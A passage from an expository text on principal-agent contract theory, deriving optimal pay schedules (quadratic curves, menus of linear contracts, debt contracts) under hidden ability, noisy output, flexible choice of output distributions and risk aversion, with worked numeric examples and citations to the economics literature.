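a line with slope θ and an entry fee of θ². At any output x, the line that pays most is the one with slope x/2, and it pays exactly x²/4. The curve is therefore the upper edge of the whole family of lines. An agent of ability 0.5 picks the line with slope 0.5 and a fee of 0.25, produces one unit and ends up with 0.25, just as he would on the curve.

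Less able agents avoid the steep lines because they produce too little to recover the fee. Ray describes a parallel case in which a seller cannot see how much buyers value a good. The buyers who value it most pay the highest entry fee in return for the lowest price per unit.

A menu gives the agent a new way to cheat. Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, call it a double deviation: the agent picks the contract meant for someone else and also chooses a different effort. Suppose an agent of ability 0.5 takes the line meant for ability 0.8, which has a fee of 0.64. His best effort on that line is 0.8, and his payoff is 0.08, against 0.125 on his own line. If he were paid on the curve instead and aimed for the output of an agent of ability 0.8, his payoff would be only 0.035. In this example, being able to adjust his effort halves his loss from 0.09 to 0.045. He still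 loses by picking the wrong line, and the same is true for every other pair of abilities. Laffont and Martimort show that replacing the schedule with a menu of its tangents works whenever the schedule is convex. Where a schedule bends downwards, its tangents lie above it, and agents could use them to collect more than the principal intended.

The method dates from the mid-1980s. Laffont and Tirole used it in 1986 for firms that supply a government. *Competition for Agency Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1987) showed that when a principal faces several potential agents, all risk-neutral, the best contract is linear in the outcome in a broad range of circumstances. An abler agent receives a larger share of his marginal output and so works closer to the first best. The menu above has the same pattern, since an agent of ability θ receives a share of θ. *On the Optimality of Menus of Linear Contracts*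 (Rogerson, 1987) and *On the design of incentive schemes under moral hazard and adverse selection* (Picard, 1987) are also early papers in this literature. Linear contracts were appealing partly because they still work when luck affects output.

When output is certain, the curve remains the best schedule even if the law forbids negative pay, because it never goes below zero. The lines rely on fees, so an agent who picks a steep line and then produces little owes the principal money. Gottlieb and Moreira show that when output depends partly on luck and pay cannot be negative, the principal should offer just one contract if all agents rank contracts in the same order by the strength of their incentives. This condition always holds when output takes only two values. Without fees to deter them, agents pick whichever contract pays them most for the work they plan to do, so extra contracts only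 raise the wage bill.

Choosing from a menu also reveals an agent's ability before he does any work. Once he has taken the line with slope 0.5, both sides know that he will work at half the efficient rate, and they could share a gain of 0.125 by switching to a slope of 1 and a higher fee. Ray warns that if agents foresee this renegotiation, abler ones will choose the low option to get the better terms later, and the principal will have to pay them more to reveal their ability honestly. Under the curve, the principal learns θ only from finished output, when nothing is left to renegotiate. This protection disappears if the two deal again because, as Laffont and Martimort point out, an agent has a reason to hide his ability in one period if he expects the principal to use that information later.

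All this assumes that agents of different ability have the same outside option. Evans (2010) lets the outside option vary with type in a model of procurement, and finds that its curvature determines whether a menu of lines is sufficient. A varying outside option can also change the shape of the best schedule. Suppose an agent of ability θ could get θ/2 elsewhere. The quadratic schedule's rent of θ²/2 is less than this for everyone with θ between 0 and 1. The best schedule becomes the straight line x/2 − 1/8 up to an output of 1, followed by x²/4 + 1/8. The less able half of agents choose outputs on the line, and the more able half choose outputs on the curve. Those on the line all work equally hard and are no better off than they would be elsewhere.

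### The role of the ability distribution

The uniform distribution entered the derivation only through the share 1 − θ. In general, let F(θ) be the share of agents with ability below θ, let f(θ) be the density at θ, and let

h(θ) = (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

This compares the number of abler agents, whose rent goes up when agents at θ work harder, with the number of agents at θ who do the extra work. Let m be the amount by which one more unit of ability lowers the marginal cost of output. The slope of pay at the output chosen by an agent of ability θ is then

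w′(x) = 1 − h(θ) m.

With x = θ + e and effort cost e²/2, m is 1, so the slope of the pay schedule is 1 − h(θ). When h is linear in θ with slope h′, pay is quadratic in x with curvature −h′/(1 − h′). For the uniform distribution, h′ is −1, so the curvature is one half.

| Distribution of ability | h(θ) | Best schedule | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − θ | x²/4 | 1/2 |
| Density 2(1 − θ) from 0 to 1 | (1 − θ)/2 | −1/12 + x/3 + x²/6 | 1/3 |
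| Exponential with mean 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/8 + x/2 | 0 |
| Share 1/θ³ above each θ, from 1 up | θ/3 | −19/12 + 3x/2 − x²/4 up to x = 3, then flat | −1/2 |

Whether the schedule has fixed and linear terms also depends on the range of ability. If ability were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2, the best schedule would be −1/16 + x/4 + x²/4 instead of x²/4.

In the exponential case, most agents have low ability, and the number of agents thins out as ability rises, with no upper limit. The ratio h is the same everywhere, so the principal wants equal effort from everyone, and the best schedule is a straight line. In the last row the tail is fatter still. There are so many abler agents relative to those at any given θ that the principal asks for less effort as ability rises, and pay is concave. Hidden ability therefore justifies convex pay only if h falls as ability rises. If h rose faster than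 θ, the formula would make output fall with ability, which no schedule can bring about. Ray explains that the principal must then ask a range of agents for the same output.

A principal who guesses the distribution of ability wrongly can lose all the gain from paying x²/4. Under that schedule, the profit from an agent of ability θ is 2θ − θ², so if mean ability is 1/2, average profit is 0.75 minus the variance of ability. The uniform distribution has a variance of 1/12, which gives a profit of 2/3. If ability were exponential with the same mean, the variance would be 1/4 and profit would drop to 0.5, the same as from paying nothing. The linear schedule x/2 − 1/8 earns 0.625 under every distribution with that mean and no ability below zero.

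Carroll and Meng use this to argue for giving every agent the same incentive. Their principal knows only the mean and the lower bound of the shock and wants the highest profit that holds for every possible distribution. The worst case is an exponential distribution, and no schedule guarantees a higher profit than one that induces constant effort. Their result requires that the principal know no upper limit on the shock. A principal who is sure that ability never exceeds 1 can guarantee a higher profit than the linear schedule does, though the best guarantee need not come from x²/4.

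### A convex schedule that is not quadratic

Quadratic cost and uniform ability are not enough either. Suppose ability makes each unit cheaper instead of adding to output, so that producing x costs x²/(2θ), with θ uniform between 1 and 2. An abler agent who copies his neighbour's output now saves x²/(2θ²) for each unit of extra ability. The share of abler agents is 2 − θ, so the principal maximizes the average of

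x − x²/(2θ) − (2 − θ)x²/(2θ²) = x − x²/θ².

The best output is x = θ²/2. The first best is x = θ, so the ablest agent again produces the efficient amount, 2, and the least able produces half of it. The slope of pay must equal the marginal cost x/θ, which is θ/2 at the chosen output. Written in terms of output, that is √(x/2), and adding up the slopes gives

w(x) = (√2/3) x^(3/2) − 1/24.

The constant again comes from the least able agent, who produces 1/2 at a cost of 1/8 and receives exactly 1/8. For each agent, pay rises faster than cost until output reaches θ²/2 and more slowly after that, so θ²/2 is his best output.

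Pay now rises with the power 3/2 of output. At the output each agent chooses, the curvature of the pay schedule is still half that of his own cost curve: 1/(2θ) compared with 1/θ. But abler agents have flatter cost curves, so the curvature of pay falls from 1/2 at the lowest output to 1/4 at the highest. In the first model, every agent had the same cost curve, shifted sideways by his ability, so one constant curvature worked for all of them.

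The schedule remains convex, so a menu of lines with slopes from 1/2 to 1 and fees from 1/8 to 17/24 can replace it. The example meets Laffont and Martimort's general condition for convexity when ability scales the cost of output in this way. The principal earns 0.583, compared with 0.563 from the best straight line and 0.75 in the first best. The gain over the line is about 4 per cent, a little over half the percentage gain from x²/4.

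## Noisy output and schedules that need only the variance

So far the principal has paid for exactly the output that the agent meant to produce. But a driver who plans for fares of 100 may end the day with 140 or 60 because of the weather. Let x be intended output and y the output the principal observes, so that

y = x + ε,

where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The agent is risk-neutral and chooses his effort before he learns ε, and neither his effort nor his ability affects the noise.

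Luck now moves the agent to steeper or flatter parts of a curved schedule, but this does not distort his effort if the schedule is quadratic.

### The variance identity

The driver of ability 50 aims for fares of 100 under the schedule y²/400, which pays him 25 without noise. If luck adds 40 to his fares or subtracts 40 with equal probability, he receives 49 on a good day and 9 on a bad one, an average of 29. Noise raises his average pay by 4 because a good day adds 24 and a bad day takes away only 16.

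In general, y² = x² + 2xε + ε². The middle term averages zero and the last averages σ². Writing E for the average over noise, the schedule w(y) = a + s y + k y²/2 therefore gives

E[w(y)] = a + s x + k x²/2 + kσ²/2.

Noise adds kσ²/2 to the agent's expected pay for x. This amount doesn't depend on x, so the agent's best effort stays the same. The principal can recover it by lowering the fixed part a by the same amount.

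The slope of pay gives the same result. At observed output y, the slope is s + k y. This is linear in y, so although good luck raises the slope and bad luck lowers it, the average is s + k x, the slope at intended output.

For the schedule x²/4, k is 1/2. If σ = 0.4, the variance is 0.16 and the deduction is 0.04, so the principal offers y²/4 − 0.04. Each agent then works as hard and expects the same pay as he did without noise, and the principal still earns 0.667. Without the deduction she would earn 0.627, only slightly more than the 0.625 she would earn from the best linear schedule that keeps every agent. The linear schedule needs no correction for noise.

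Misjudging the variance reduces profit modestly. If the principal deducts 0.04 but σ is actually 0.5, she overpays everyone by 0.0225. If σ is actually 0.3, the same deduction means she underpays by 0.0175, agents with ability below about 0.19 refuse the contract, and profit falls to 0.648. In both cases, the agents who accept the contract work as hard as planned.

The identity also requires the schedule to stay quadratic when observed output is negative, so the principal must pay as much for −0.4 as for 0.4. If the principal paid nothing for negative output and the noise were normally distributed with σ = 0.4, an agent of ability zero would face an average slope of 0.08 at zero output instead of zero, and would do a little work that the principal did not want to pay for.

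### Why a power of 3/2 needs more

When ability lowered the cost of producing each unit, the best pay rose with output to the power 3/2. Its slope, √(y/2), is not linear in output y, so the effects of good and bad luck no longer cancel.

One kind of noise adds or subtracts 0.4 with equal probability. A second, lopsided kind subtracts 0.2 with probability 0.8 and adds 0.8 with probability 0.2. Both have mean zero and variance 0.16. The table shows how much each adds to average pay.

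| Intended output | y²/4, either noise | Power 3/2, even noise | Power 3/2, lopsided noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

Under the power 3/2, the extra average pay that noise creates shrinks as intended output rises, so noise weakens the incentive to work. At an intended output of 0.5, the average slope falls from 0.5 to 0.447 with the even noise and to 0.471 with the lopsided noise. No fixed deduction can restore the slope, and a principal who knew only the variance could not calculate the right correction.

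A cubic schedule is an intermediate case. The average of y³ is x³ + 3σ²x plus the average of ε³. Noise changes the incentive here too, but the principal can correct for it by subtracting 3σ²y and a constant if she knows both the variance and the average of ε³. Each further whole power requires one more fact about the noise, and a power of 3/2 requires infinitely many.

She can avoid the problem by offering the menu of tangents instead, because good and bad luck average out under a linear schedule, whatever the distribution of the noise.

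### Lines for any noise, quadratics for a known variance

Evans (2010) recounts in *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* that Laffont and Tirole showed in 1986 that a menu of linear contracts still works with a mean-zero error if both sides are risk-neutral. Picard studied hidden effort and hidden ability together in a paper that circulated in 1986 and was published in 1987. Guesnerie, Picard and Rey (1989) then studied the risk-neutral case in *Adverse selection and moral hazard with risk neutral agents*.

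Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992), in *Noisy Observation in Adverse Selection Models*, show that linear schedules can work for any unbiased noise, a property they call universal implementation. Quadratic schedules require the principal to know the variance of the noise, but nothing else about it. Balmaceda (2019), in *Contracting with moral hazard, adverse selection and risk neutrality*, summarizes this literature as finding that in most such models noise does not reduce the principal's payoff, as long as it is independent of the agent's type and there is no limit on what the agent can be made to pay.

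Ray sets out when each kind of schedule works, for a buyer who pays a seller according to a tariff. A buyer picks whichever tariff costs least, whereas an agent picks whichever schedule pays most, so the conditions have to be turned upside down for pay:

- A menu of lines works, as it did without noise, if the pay the principal wants to reproduce is convex in intended output.
- A family of quadratics also works where that pay bends downwards, as long as it does so smoothly.

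To see how the quadratics do this, let T(x) be the target pay, and suppose that its slope never falls faster than at some rate B. For each output m that the principal wants from some agent, she offers the schedule

T(m) + T′(m)(y − m) − B(y − m)²/2 + Bσ²/2.

Without noise, the first three terms would equal the target at m and lie on or below it everywhere else. Noise lowers their average by Bσ²/2, and the last term adds that amount back. An agent who may choose any schedule and any effort can therefore never expect more than T(x) for producing x, and he can always expect T(x) by choosing the schedule made for that output. Because these quadratics bend downwards, the correction raises pay instead of lowering it.

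The fat-tailed distribution of ability from the previous section gives an example. The best pay there was −19/12 + 3x/2 − x²/4 up to an output of 3, and a flat 2/3 beyond it. An agent of ability 1 produces 5/3, where the tangent has a slope of 2/3. An agent of ability 3 is supposed to produce 3 without effort and receive 2/3. If the principal offered tangents, this agent could choose the one meant for ability 1, exert effort of 2/3, and keep 4/3 after the cost of effort, twice as much.

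With B = 1/2, the family of quadratics reduces to

2/3 − (y − m)²/4 + σ²/4,

where the agent may name any m from 3 upwards. Agents of ability below 3 name 3 and fall short of it by as much as the principal intends. Abler agents name the output they can reach without effort. The agent of ability 3 can now expect no more than 0.667 whatever he chooses.

Quadratics cannot exactly reproduce pay whose slope drops suddenly, such as the curve that became flat at x = 1, or pay that jumps, such as a single bonus. A larger B approximates a sudden drop in slope more closely. But it also increases the penalty for straying from m, even through bad luck, and the cost of a mistake about σ², which is B/2 times the size of the mistake.

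When target pay is convex, as with x²/4, and the principal knows the variance, the single curve and the menu of lines bring the same profit. The menu is worth using mainly when she doesn't know the variance. Melumad and Reichelstein (1989), in *Value of Communication in Agencies*, likewise find conditions under which a menu gains nothing over one contract based on the observed outcome, and other cases where it allows more efficient incentives.

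### When the agent sees the shock first

The identity holds only if the driver decides how long to work before he knows the weather. If he checks the weather first, he knows which part of the curve he is on and adjusts his effort to it.

Under y²/4, an agent of ability 0.5 behaves as if his ability were 0.9 when he learns that luck will add 0.4, and 0.1 when he learns that it will subtract 0.4. His effort is then 0.9 or 0.1 instead of a steady 0.5. Average effort and output stay the same, but his average effort cost rises from 0.125 to 0.205. This waste of 0.08 is almost twice the 0.042 advantage of x²/4 over the best linear schedule that keeps everyone.

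Under a linear schedule with a slope of 0.5, he would exert effort of 0.5 whatever the weather. Carroll and Meng call a contract reliable if it induces the same effort at every shock. A reliable contract works equally well whether the agent learns the shock before or after he chooses his effort, so a principal who is unsure of the timing has another reason to prefer linear schedules.

### When the principal cannot collect the deduction

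Under y²/4 − 0.04, pay is negative whenever observed output is between −0.4 and 0.4. If the law forbids negative pay, or the agent has no money, the deduction faces the same obstacle as the fixed fee.

In the base model with c = 1 and no hidden ability, matched pay of y²/2 earned the principal about 1/2 without noise. With noise and no deduction, she pays an extra σ²/2, so she earns about 1/2 − σ²/2. The best straight line without a fee still earns 1/4, so the curve has no advantage once σ² reaches 1/2. For any curvature k, profit is 1/(2(2 − k)) − kσ²/2.

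| Variance σ² | Straight line, k = 0 | Gentle curve, k = 0.5 | Matched curve, k near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.16 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 0.420 |
| 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.258 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.250 |

The gentle curve is never the best of the three. Each increase in k adds the same amount to the cost of noise, but the gain in profit grows as k rises, so the principal should choose either almost full curvature or none.

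These figures don't account for negative outputs, which is a serious omission at the bottom of the table. If the noise is normal and σ² is 1/2, output is negative about 8 per cent of the time under the matched curve and 24 per cent under the line, so the crossing point of 1/2 is only approximate.

If the principal keeps the deduction but waives it when the agent cannot pay, she rewards him for aiming low. Suppose luck adds or subtracts 0.4, and she pays y²/2 − 0.08, or nothing if that is negative. An agent who aims for 1 produces 0.6 or 1.4 and never owes money. His pay averages 0.5, which just covers his effort cost. If he aims for 0.4, he produces 0 or 0.8 and receives 0 or 0.24. That averages 0.12 against an effort cost of 0.08, so he is better off by 0.04. Any smaller deduction has the same effect, because under matched pay the agent already had almost no reason to prefer 1.

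A debt contract also does better than a line here. With normal noise and σ = 0.4, a contract that pays the agent everything above about 0.475 induces effort of about 0.77 and earns the principal about 0.42, the same as the matched curve. The principal has to know the shape of the noise to choose the 0.475 threshold, but not to choose the curve. But the curve has a slope above 1 at outputs above 1, so she loses money on any extra output that noise adds in that range.

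Balmaceda excludes schedules of that kind by requiring that the principal's return never fall as output rises. As in the previous section, a floor on pay can make it best to offer everyone the same contract. His main condition is that effort and ability can substitute for each other at the same rate at every level of output. The contract is a debt contract under a further condition on how output signals effort.

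Limits on what the agent can lose also mean that hidden ability and hidden effort can no longer be treated as separate problems. *Optimal contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* considers a seller whose production cost and effort are both hidden. The best contract always combines features of both problems, even when production and effort are technically separate. *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, a survey of regulation by Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), describes a similar change in auditing. If penalties are unlimited, a government can get close to the full-information result by auditing rarely and punishing heavily, even when it measures costs with error. If penalties are limited, it has to audit every firm that reports sufficiently low productivity.

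### Losses under the curve and under the menu

The single curve and the menu give each agent the same expected pay, but they divide good and bad luck differently. An agent of ability θ who takes his own line receives θy − θ². Under the corrected curve he receives y²/4 − σ²/4. Since he aims for 2θ, the curve pays him

(ε² − σ²)/4

more than the line does. He does better under the curve when luck, good or bad, moves output by more than σ, and slightly worse when it moves output by less.

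The difference is largest when output is very low. If observed output is zero, an agent of ability 1 owes the principal 1 under the menu, and one of ability 0.5 owes 0.25. Under the curve with σ = 0.4, each owes 0.04. Only agents with ability below 0.2 would owe less under the menu. All agents also bear the cost of their effort.

If output never falls below zero, a principal can therefore use the curve when each agent can afford to lose 0.04. To use the whole menu, she would need agents who choose the steepest line to be able to pay 1, or a way to stop agents who cannot pay that much from choosing it.

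## An agent who chooses the whole distribution of output

In the noisy model, luck added or subtracted the same amounts whatever the driver did. Real drivers have some control over the risks they face. One who waits at the airport for long trips has very good days and very bad ones, while one who takes short trips in the city centre earns about the same every day. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) lets the agent choose any probability distribution over outputs, and derives a very general version of the idea that pay should follow cost. Whether the pay schedule should then be a curve or a straight line depends on a detail that the phrase "quadratic cost" leaves open.

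### The incentive constraint at each output

The agent chooses a distribution μ over outputs from zero up to some maximum, at a cost C(μ) that the principal knows. He values pay according to a utility function u, and pay cannot be negative. The model makes two assumptions about cost:

- Better distributions cost at least as much. One distribution is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level of output.
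- Cost is smooth. If the agent moves a small probability ε from output x to output x′, his cost changes by about ε(c_μ(x′) − c_μ(x)). Here c_μ(x) is the marginal cost of making output x more likely, set to zero at the lowest output.

Cost is also convex, which doesn't restrict the model because the agent can randomize. If choosing between two distributions by coin toss costs less than producing their mixture directly, he will do that. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) uses the same argument and defines the cost of a distribution as the average cost of the cheapest randomization that generates it.

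Moving ε from x to x′ also changes the agent's utility from pay, by ε(u(w(x′)) − u(w(x))). He gains from the move if the gap between the utility of pay and marginal cost is wider at x′ than at x. So he is content with μ only if the gap is the same at every output that μ produces, and no wider at any other output. At every output that occurs, therefore,

u(w(x)) = c_μ(x) + m,

where m is a constant. At outputs that never occur, the utility of pay can be lower.

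This argument rules out only small changes. Because the cost function is convex, a large change costs at least as much as the marginal costs at μ imply, so if no small change is worthwhile, no large one is either.

The principal can therefore get any distribution she wants, and her choice determines the pay schedule except for the constant m. If pay cannot be negative, the cheapest m is zero. A risk-neutral agent then receives c_μ(x), the marginal cost of the output he produced.

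### Why evidence of effort no longer matters

An older view, which goes back to Holmstrom's 1979 model, holds that pay should reward outputs that are evidence of effort. In slides on their paper, Georgiadis and colleagues give the standard formula for a risk-averse agent who either works or shirks:

1/u′(w(x)) = A + B(1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)).

A and B are constants, and f_L/f_H measures how likely an output is under shirking relative to working. Pay is high where this ratio is low, whether or not the output is high.

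Suppose a risk-neutral agent can produce 0, 1 or 2. If he works, at a cost of 0.1, the probabilities of these outputs are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If he shirks, they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. An output of 1 is three times as likely when he works, but an output of 2 is more likely when he shirks. The cheapest contract that gets him to work pays 0.25 for an output of 1 and nothing for 0 or 2.

That contract fails if the agent can choose the distribution freely. He would never let an output of 2 occur, because an output of 1 costs him no more and earns him 0.25. The same reasoning applies to any distribution, so under the first assumption about cost, pay never falls as output rises among the outputs that occur.

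To use the standard formula, the principal must judge each output against a particular alternative, here shirking. An agent who can shift probability between any two outputs has no such fixed alternative. Georgiadis and colleagues write that there is then "no useful notion of informativeness" on which to base pay. Output is still evidence of disobedience if the target distribution excludes it, and the principal can then pay the agent nothing.

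### Two costs that are both quadratic

In their running example, cost depends on the average of some increasing function c(x):

C(μ) = K(E[c(x)]),

where E stands for the average over μ and K is increasing and convex. The function c measures how much effort each output takes, and K turns average effort into cost. Writing α for average effort, the marginal cost of making output x more likely is K′(α)c(x), so the cheapest pay for a risk-neutral agent is

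w(x) = K′(α)c(x).

If c(x) = x²/2 and K leaves average effort unchanged, the agent bears a separate cost for each output. A driver who tires himself out on a long day and recovers overnight has a cost of this kind. K′ is then 1, so the cheapest pay is x²/2 for every distribution the principal might want. Pay equals cost at each output, so the agent never earns a rent. If the cost is scaled by 0.01, the driver could bring in 100 every day, at a cost of 50, or alternate between 140 and 60, at costs of 98 and 18. The schedule x²/200 pays him those amounts.

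If instead cost is half the square of mean output, then c(x) = x and K(α) = α²/2. This suits a driver whose main effort is learning the city, which raises his average fares but takes the same effort on good days and bad ones. The cheapest pay schedule is then αx, a straight line whose slope equals the target mean. Average pay is α², twice the cost, so the agent's rent is α²/2.

The principal's best profit is 1/2 when the agent's cost arises output by output and 1/4 when it depends on the mean. When output was certain, matched pay also gave 1/2 and the half share 1/4, but that difference came from the schedules the principal could use. Here she may use any schedule that never goes below zero, and the difference comes from the agent's cost.

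An agent who produces x with certainty bears a cost of x²/2 in both cases. Someone who had observed only outputs produced with certainty could not distinguish the two costs from each other or from the many costs in between, one of which is in the table.

| Cost of a distribution | Best target | Cheapest pay | Profit | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average of x² | output of 1 for certain | x²/2 | 0.500 | 0 |
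| Half of (average of x^1.5)^(4/3) | output of 0.75 for certain | 0.577 x^1.5 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Half the square of average x | any distribution with mean 0.5 | x/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The half share earns the principal 0.25 in both the top and bottom rows, so it is a safe choice when she doesn't know which cost she faces. The curve x²/2 is a worse choice because an agent whose cost depends only on the mean can make output riskier at no extra cost.

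The distinction also changes the interpretation of the extra σ²/2 that noise added to matched pay. In the noisy model, the agent's cost depended on intended output, which is the mean of observed output, so he received the extra pay for variation that cost him nothing. If his cost had instead depended on each observed output, the same extra pay would have covered a real cost.

### How a convex K creates rent

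When output was certain, a bonus of 0.5 for reaching an output of 1 worked as well as any curve. Suppose the agent can also choose to reach 1 with probability p and otherwise produce nothing. If his cost depends on mean output, it is p²/2, so halving his chance of the bonus cuts his cost to a quarter. With a bonus of 0.5, he chooses p = 0.5, and the principal earns 0.25. To make him certain to reach 1, she would have to offer a bonus of 1, which would leave her nothing. If each output instead has its own cost, weighted by its probability, halving the chance halves the cost, and a bonus slightly above 0.5 is enough to make him certain to reach 1.

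In general, the rent is

K′(α)α − K(α).

The principal pays for all of the agent's average effort at the rate K′(α), the marginal cost of the last unit. If K is linear, every unit costs the same and the agent earns no rent. If K is convex, the rent is the same triangle between pay and marginal cost as under the half share, but here the principal can't remove it by curving the schedule.

Krähmer (2025), in *Optimal monopoly regulation with flexible investments*, finds that the distinction between linear and strictly convex costs also matters in a different setting. A firm secretly invests to reduce its production costs, and only the firm sees the result. Its expected gain is linear in the probabilities it chooses, so with a strictly convex investment cost it gains on everything below the margin. The regulator must then accept some inefficiency in investment or production. With a linear investment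 cost, the regulator can reach the first best even without observing the investment or its result.

When K is convex, c determines the shape of pay and K′(α) determines its scale. Suppose c(x) = x²/2 but K(α) = α², so that cost rises faster than average effort. The cheapest pay is still quadratic, with curvature k = 2α. An agent who is paid kx²/2 and chooses a deterministic output produces √k. If the principal cuts every payment by 19 per cent from k = 1, output falls by 10 per cent. Convexity in K thus removes the abrupt change in output at k = 1, but the principal has to leave the agent a rent. Her best curvature is about 0.63, which earns her 0.595 out of a first-best surplus of 0.75.

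### Participation and the constant

If the agent can pay a fee, the participation constraint, rather than the floor on pay, determines m. If the cost depends on the mean, the principal would ask for a mean of 1 and pay x − 1/2 + U, which is the straight line with a slope of 1 and a fixed fee. If the cost arises output by output, she would pay x²/2 + U. Her profit is 1/2 − U in both cases, so the difference between the two costs affects her profit only when pay cannot be negative.

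With the floor in place, the mean-based cost gives an agent on the half share a rent of 0.125, so an outside option worth up to that much costs the principal nothing. If the outside option U is larger, the principal does best to offer a steeper line. At U = 0.25, the best slope is about 0.71. The agent's mean output rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and profit falls from 0.25 to 0.207. With the output-by-output cost, the agent earns no rent, so the principal has to add the full 0.25 to every payment, which leaves her with a profit of 0.25.

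### Why a single certain output is often best

The principal can obtain any distribution, but if the agent is risk-neutral and c is strictly convex, she wants him to produce one output level for certain. Replacing a spread of outputs with their average leaves mean output unchanged but reduces average effort, and therefore pay. For example, if the agent produces 0 or 2 with equal probability, the schedule x²/2 pays him 1 on average, which equals his average output. If he produces 1 for certain, it pays him 0.5.

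Georgiadis and colleagues derive this from a condition on the principal's marginal profit from each output. With a risk-neutral agent, that marginal profit is x minus a multiple of c(x), and the principal wants only the outputs that maximize it. If c is strictly convex, marginal profit has a single peak. If c is strictly concave, so that risk lowers the cost of production, marginal profit is highest at one or both extremes, and the best distribution uses only the lowest and highest possible outputs.

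If the principal wants only one output, a single bonus does as well as the whole quadratic payment curve, just as it did when output was certain. This weakens the case for the curve in the setting that suits it best. The curve is more useful when she wants different outputs on different occasions.

### Agents of different ability

Differences in ability also give the principal a reason to want several outputs. Castro-Pires and colleagues study a case in which an agent of ability θ bears a cost of 1 − θ times the average of a convex function of output. Pay has no floor, and each agent's outside option is zero. The principal offers a menu of contracts, each with an output target and a bonus for reaching it. Each agent reaches his target with certainty, so the principal can detect any shortfall. Hidden effort therefore doesn't matter, and all the rent comes from hidden ability.

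Let the convex function be x²/2, and write c for 1 − θ, as in the base model. If c is uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 1, the best target for an agent with cost parameter c is 1/(2c − 1/2). The ablest agent produces 2, the efficient amount, and the least able produces 2/3 instead of 1. The bonuses all lie on the curve

w(x) = x²/8 + x/2 − 1/6.

This is exactly quadratic. In the earlier example, where cost was x²/(2θ) and θ was uniform, pay rose with the power 3/2. So whether the best schedule is quadratic can depend on whether c or its inverse is uniformly distributed. However, the quadratic schedule earns the principal only slightly more than the best linear schedule with a fee, 0.549 on average compared with 0.542.

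The principal could also post the curve as a single schedule for everyone, with zero pay wherever the formula is negative, and let each agent choose his own target. A menu lets her pay an agent very little for any output other than the target he picked. A single schedule limits this, because it must also pay adequately for the outputs she wants from other agents. Castro-Pires and colleagues prove that a government setting income taxes does as well with a single schedule as with a menu, in a model where agents are risk-averse and risk is costly to produce.

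When more risk lowers the agent's production costs, hidden effort does matter. The best contracts then consist of a base payment and a bonus for the highest possible output. To keep agents from choosing contracts meant for those of different ability, the bonus must not fall as ability rises. Requiring abler agents to reach the highest output more often isn't enough, because with their lower costs they might do so even for a smaller bonus. In one example, the principal offers everyone the same contract, although she would treat agents differently if she could control their effort directly.

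Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, keeps the floor on pay and assumes two types of agent. A contract's power is the rate K′(α) at which it pays for effort, and its range is the set of outputs for which it pays that rate. Liu finds that if c is convex, and the principal would not give the less able agent a higher-powered contract if she could see ability, then she can do as well as possible by offering both types the same contract, with no restriction on its range.

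This result gives the principal no reason to curve the schedule when cost is quadratic in the mean. Suppose an agent's cost is c/2 times the square of mean output. A principal who knew c would ask for a mean of 1/(2c) and offer a slope of 1/2, whatever c was. She therefore loses nothing by not knowing c, because the half share is her best offer to every agent. If she could charge fees, she would no longer want to offer every agent the half share, and not knowing c would matter.

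Liu's own example shows that a contract's range can separate agents when its slope cannot. The less able agent's cost is the square of mean output and the abler agent's is two-thirds of its cube, with outputs between 0 and 0.5. Under the best menu, the less able agent produces a mean of about 0.232 and the abler one about 0.421. The less able agent is paid 0.46 per unit and the abler one only 0.35, the opposite of the earlier menu of lines, where abler agents took steeper contracts. The principal limits the range to stop the abler agent from taking the better rate. She can offer a bonus of 0.108 for producing 0.232 and one of 0.149 for producing 0.421. After the cost of effort, the abler agent gets 0.099 from either bonus.

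### How much freedom agents really have

Georgiadis and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may have only limited flexibility. An agent may be unable to produce some distributions even when a better one is possible. For instance, a driver may be able to bring in more on average but not exactly 100 every day.

Their results on pay still hold under limits of this kind if the agent can make small changes in every direction around the target distribution. They also hold, with minor adjustments, if each outcome has some minimum probability that the agent can't avoid, because he can still allocate the remaining probability as he likes. But the method does not work for most versions of Holmstrom's model, so evidence of effort can still matter there.

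*Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (2023) shows that one can formally rewrite any hidden-effort model as a choice among distributions by assigning an infinite cost to those the agent cannot produce. The noisy model fits this description, since the agent could choose only intended output plus a fixed noise. But with infinite costs, the cost function is no longer smooth, so the condition at each output no longer follows.

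The only remaining condition is on the average slope of pay. With c = 1, a straight line with a slope of 1 and the curve y/2 + y²/4 both lead the noisy agent to aim for an output of 1. If he could adjust the probability of each output separately at a smooth cost, the two schedules could not both lead him to choose the same distribution with three or more outputs. When an agent has less control over the randomness in his output, more schedules produce the same effort, and his cost alone does less to determine the shape of his pay.

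## A risk-averse agent

So far the agent has cared only about average pay. A risk-averse agent values extra money less when pay is already high, and the schedule has to account for this too. Depending on how quickly that value falls as pay rises, the best schedule can be exactly quadratic, a straight line, or a curve that bends downwards.

Output is again y = e + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ². The principal is still risk-neutral, and the agent chooses effort before he learns ε.

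### Paying for evidence

Let u(w) be the agent's utility from pay w, from which he subtracts his effort cost. Suppose the principal wants effort e. Holmstrom showed that the cheapest schedule satisfies

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ f_e(y)/f(y).

Here f(y) is the probability density of output y when the agent chooses effort e, and f_e(y) is the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The ratio f_e(y)/f(y), which statisticians call the score, is positive for outputs that extra effort would make more likely.

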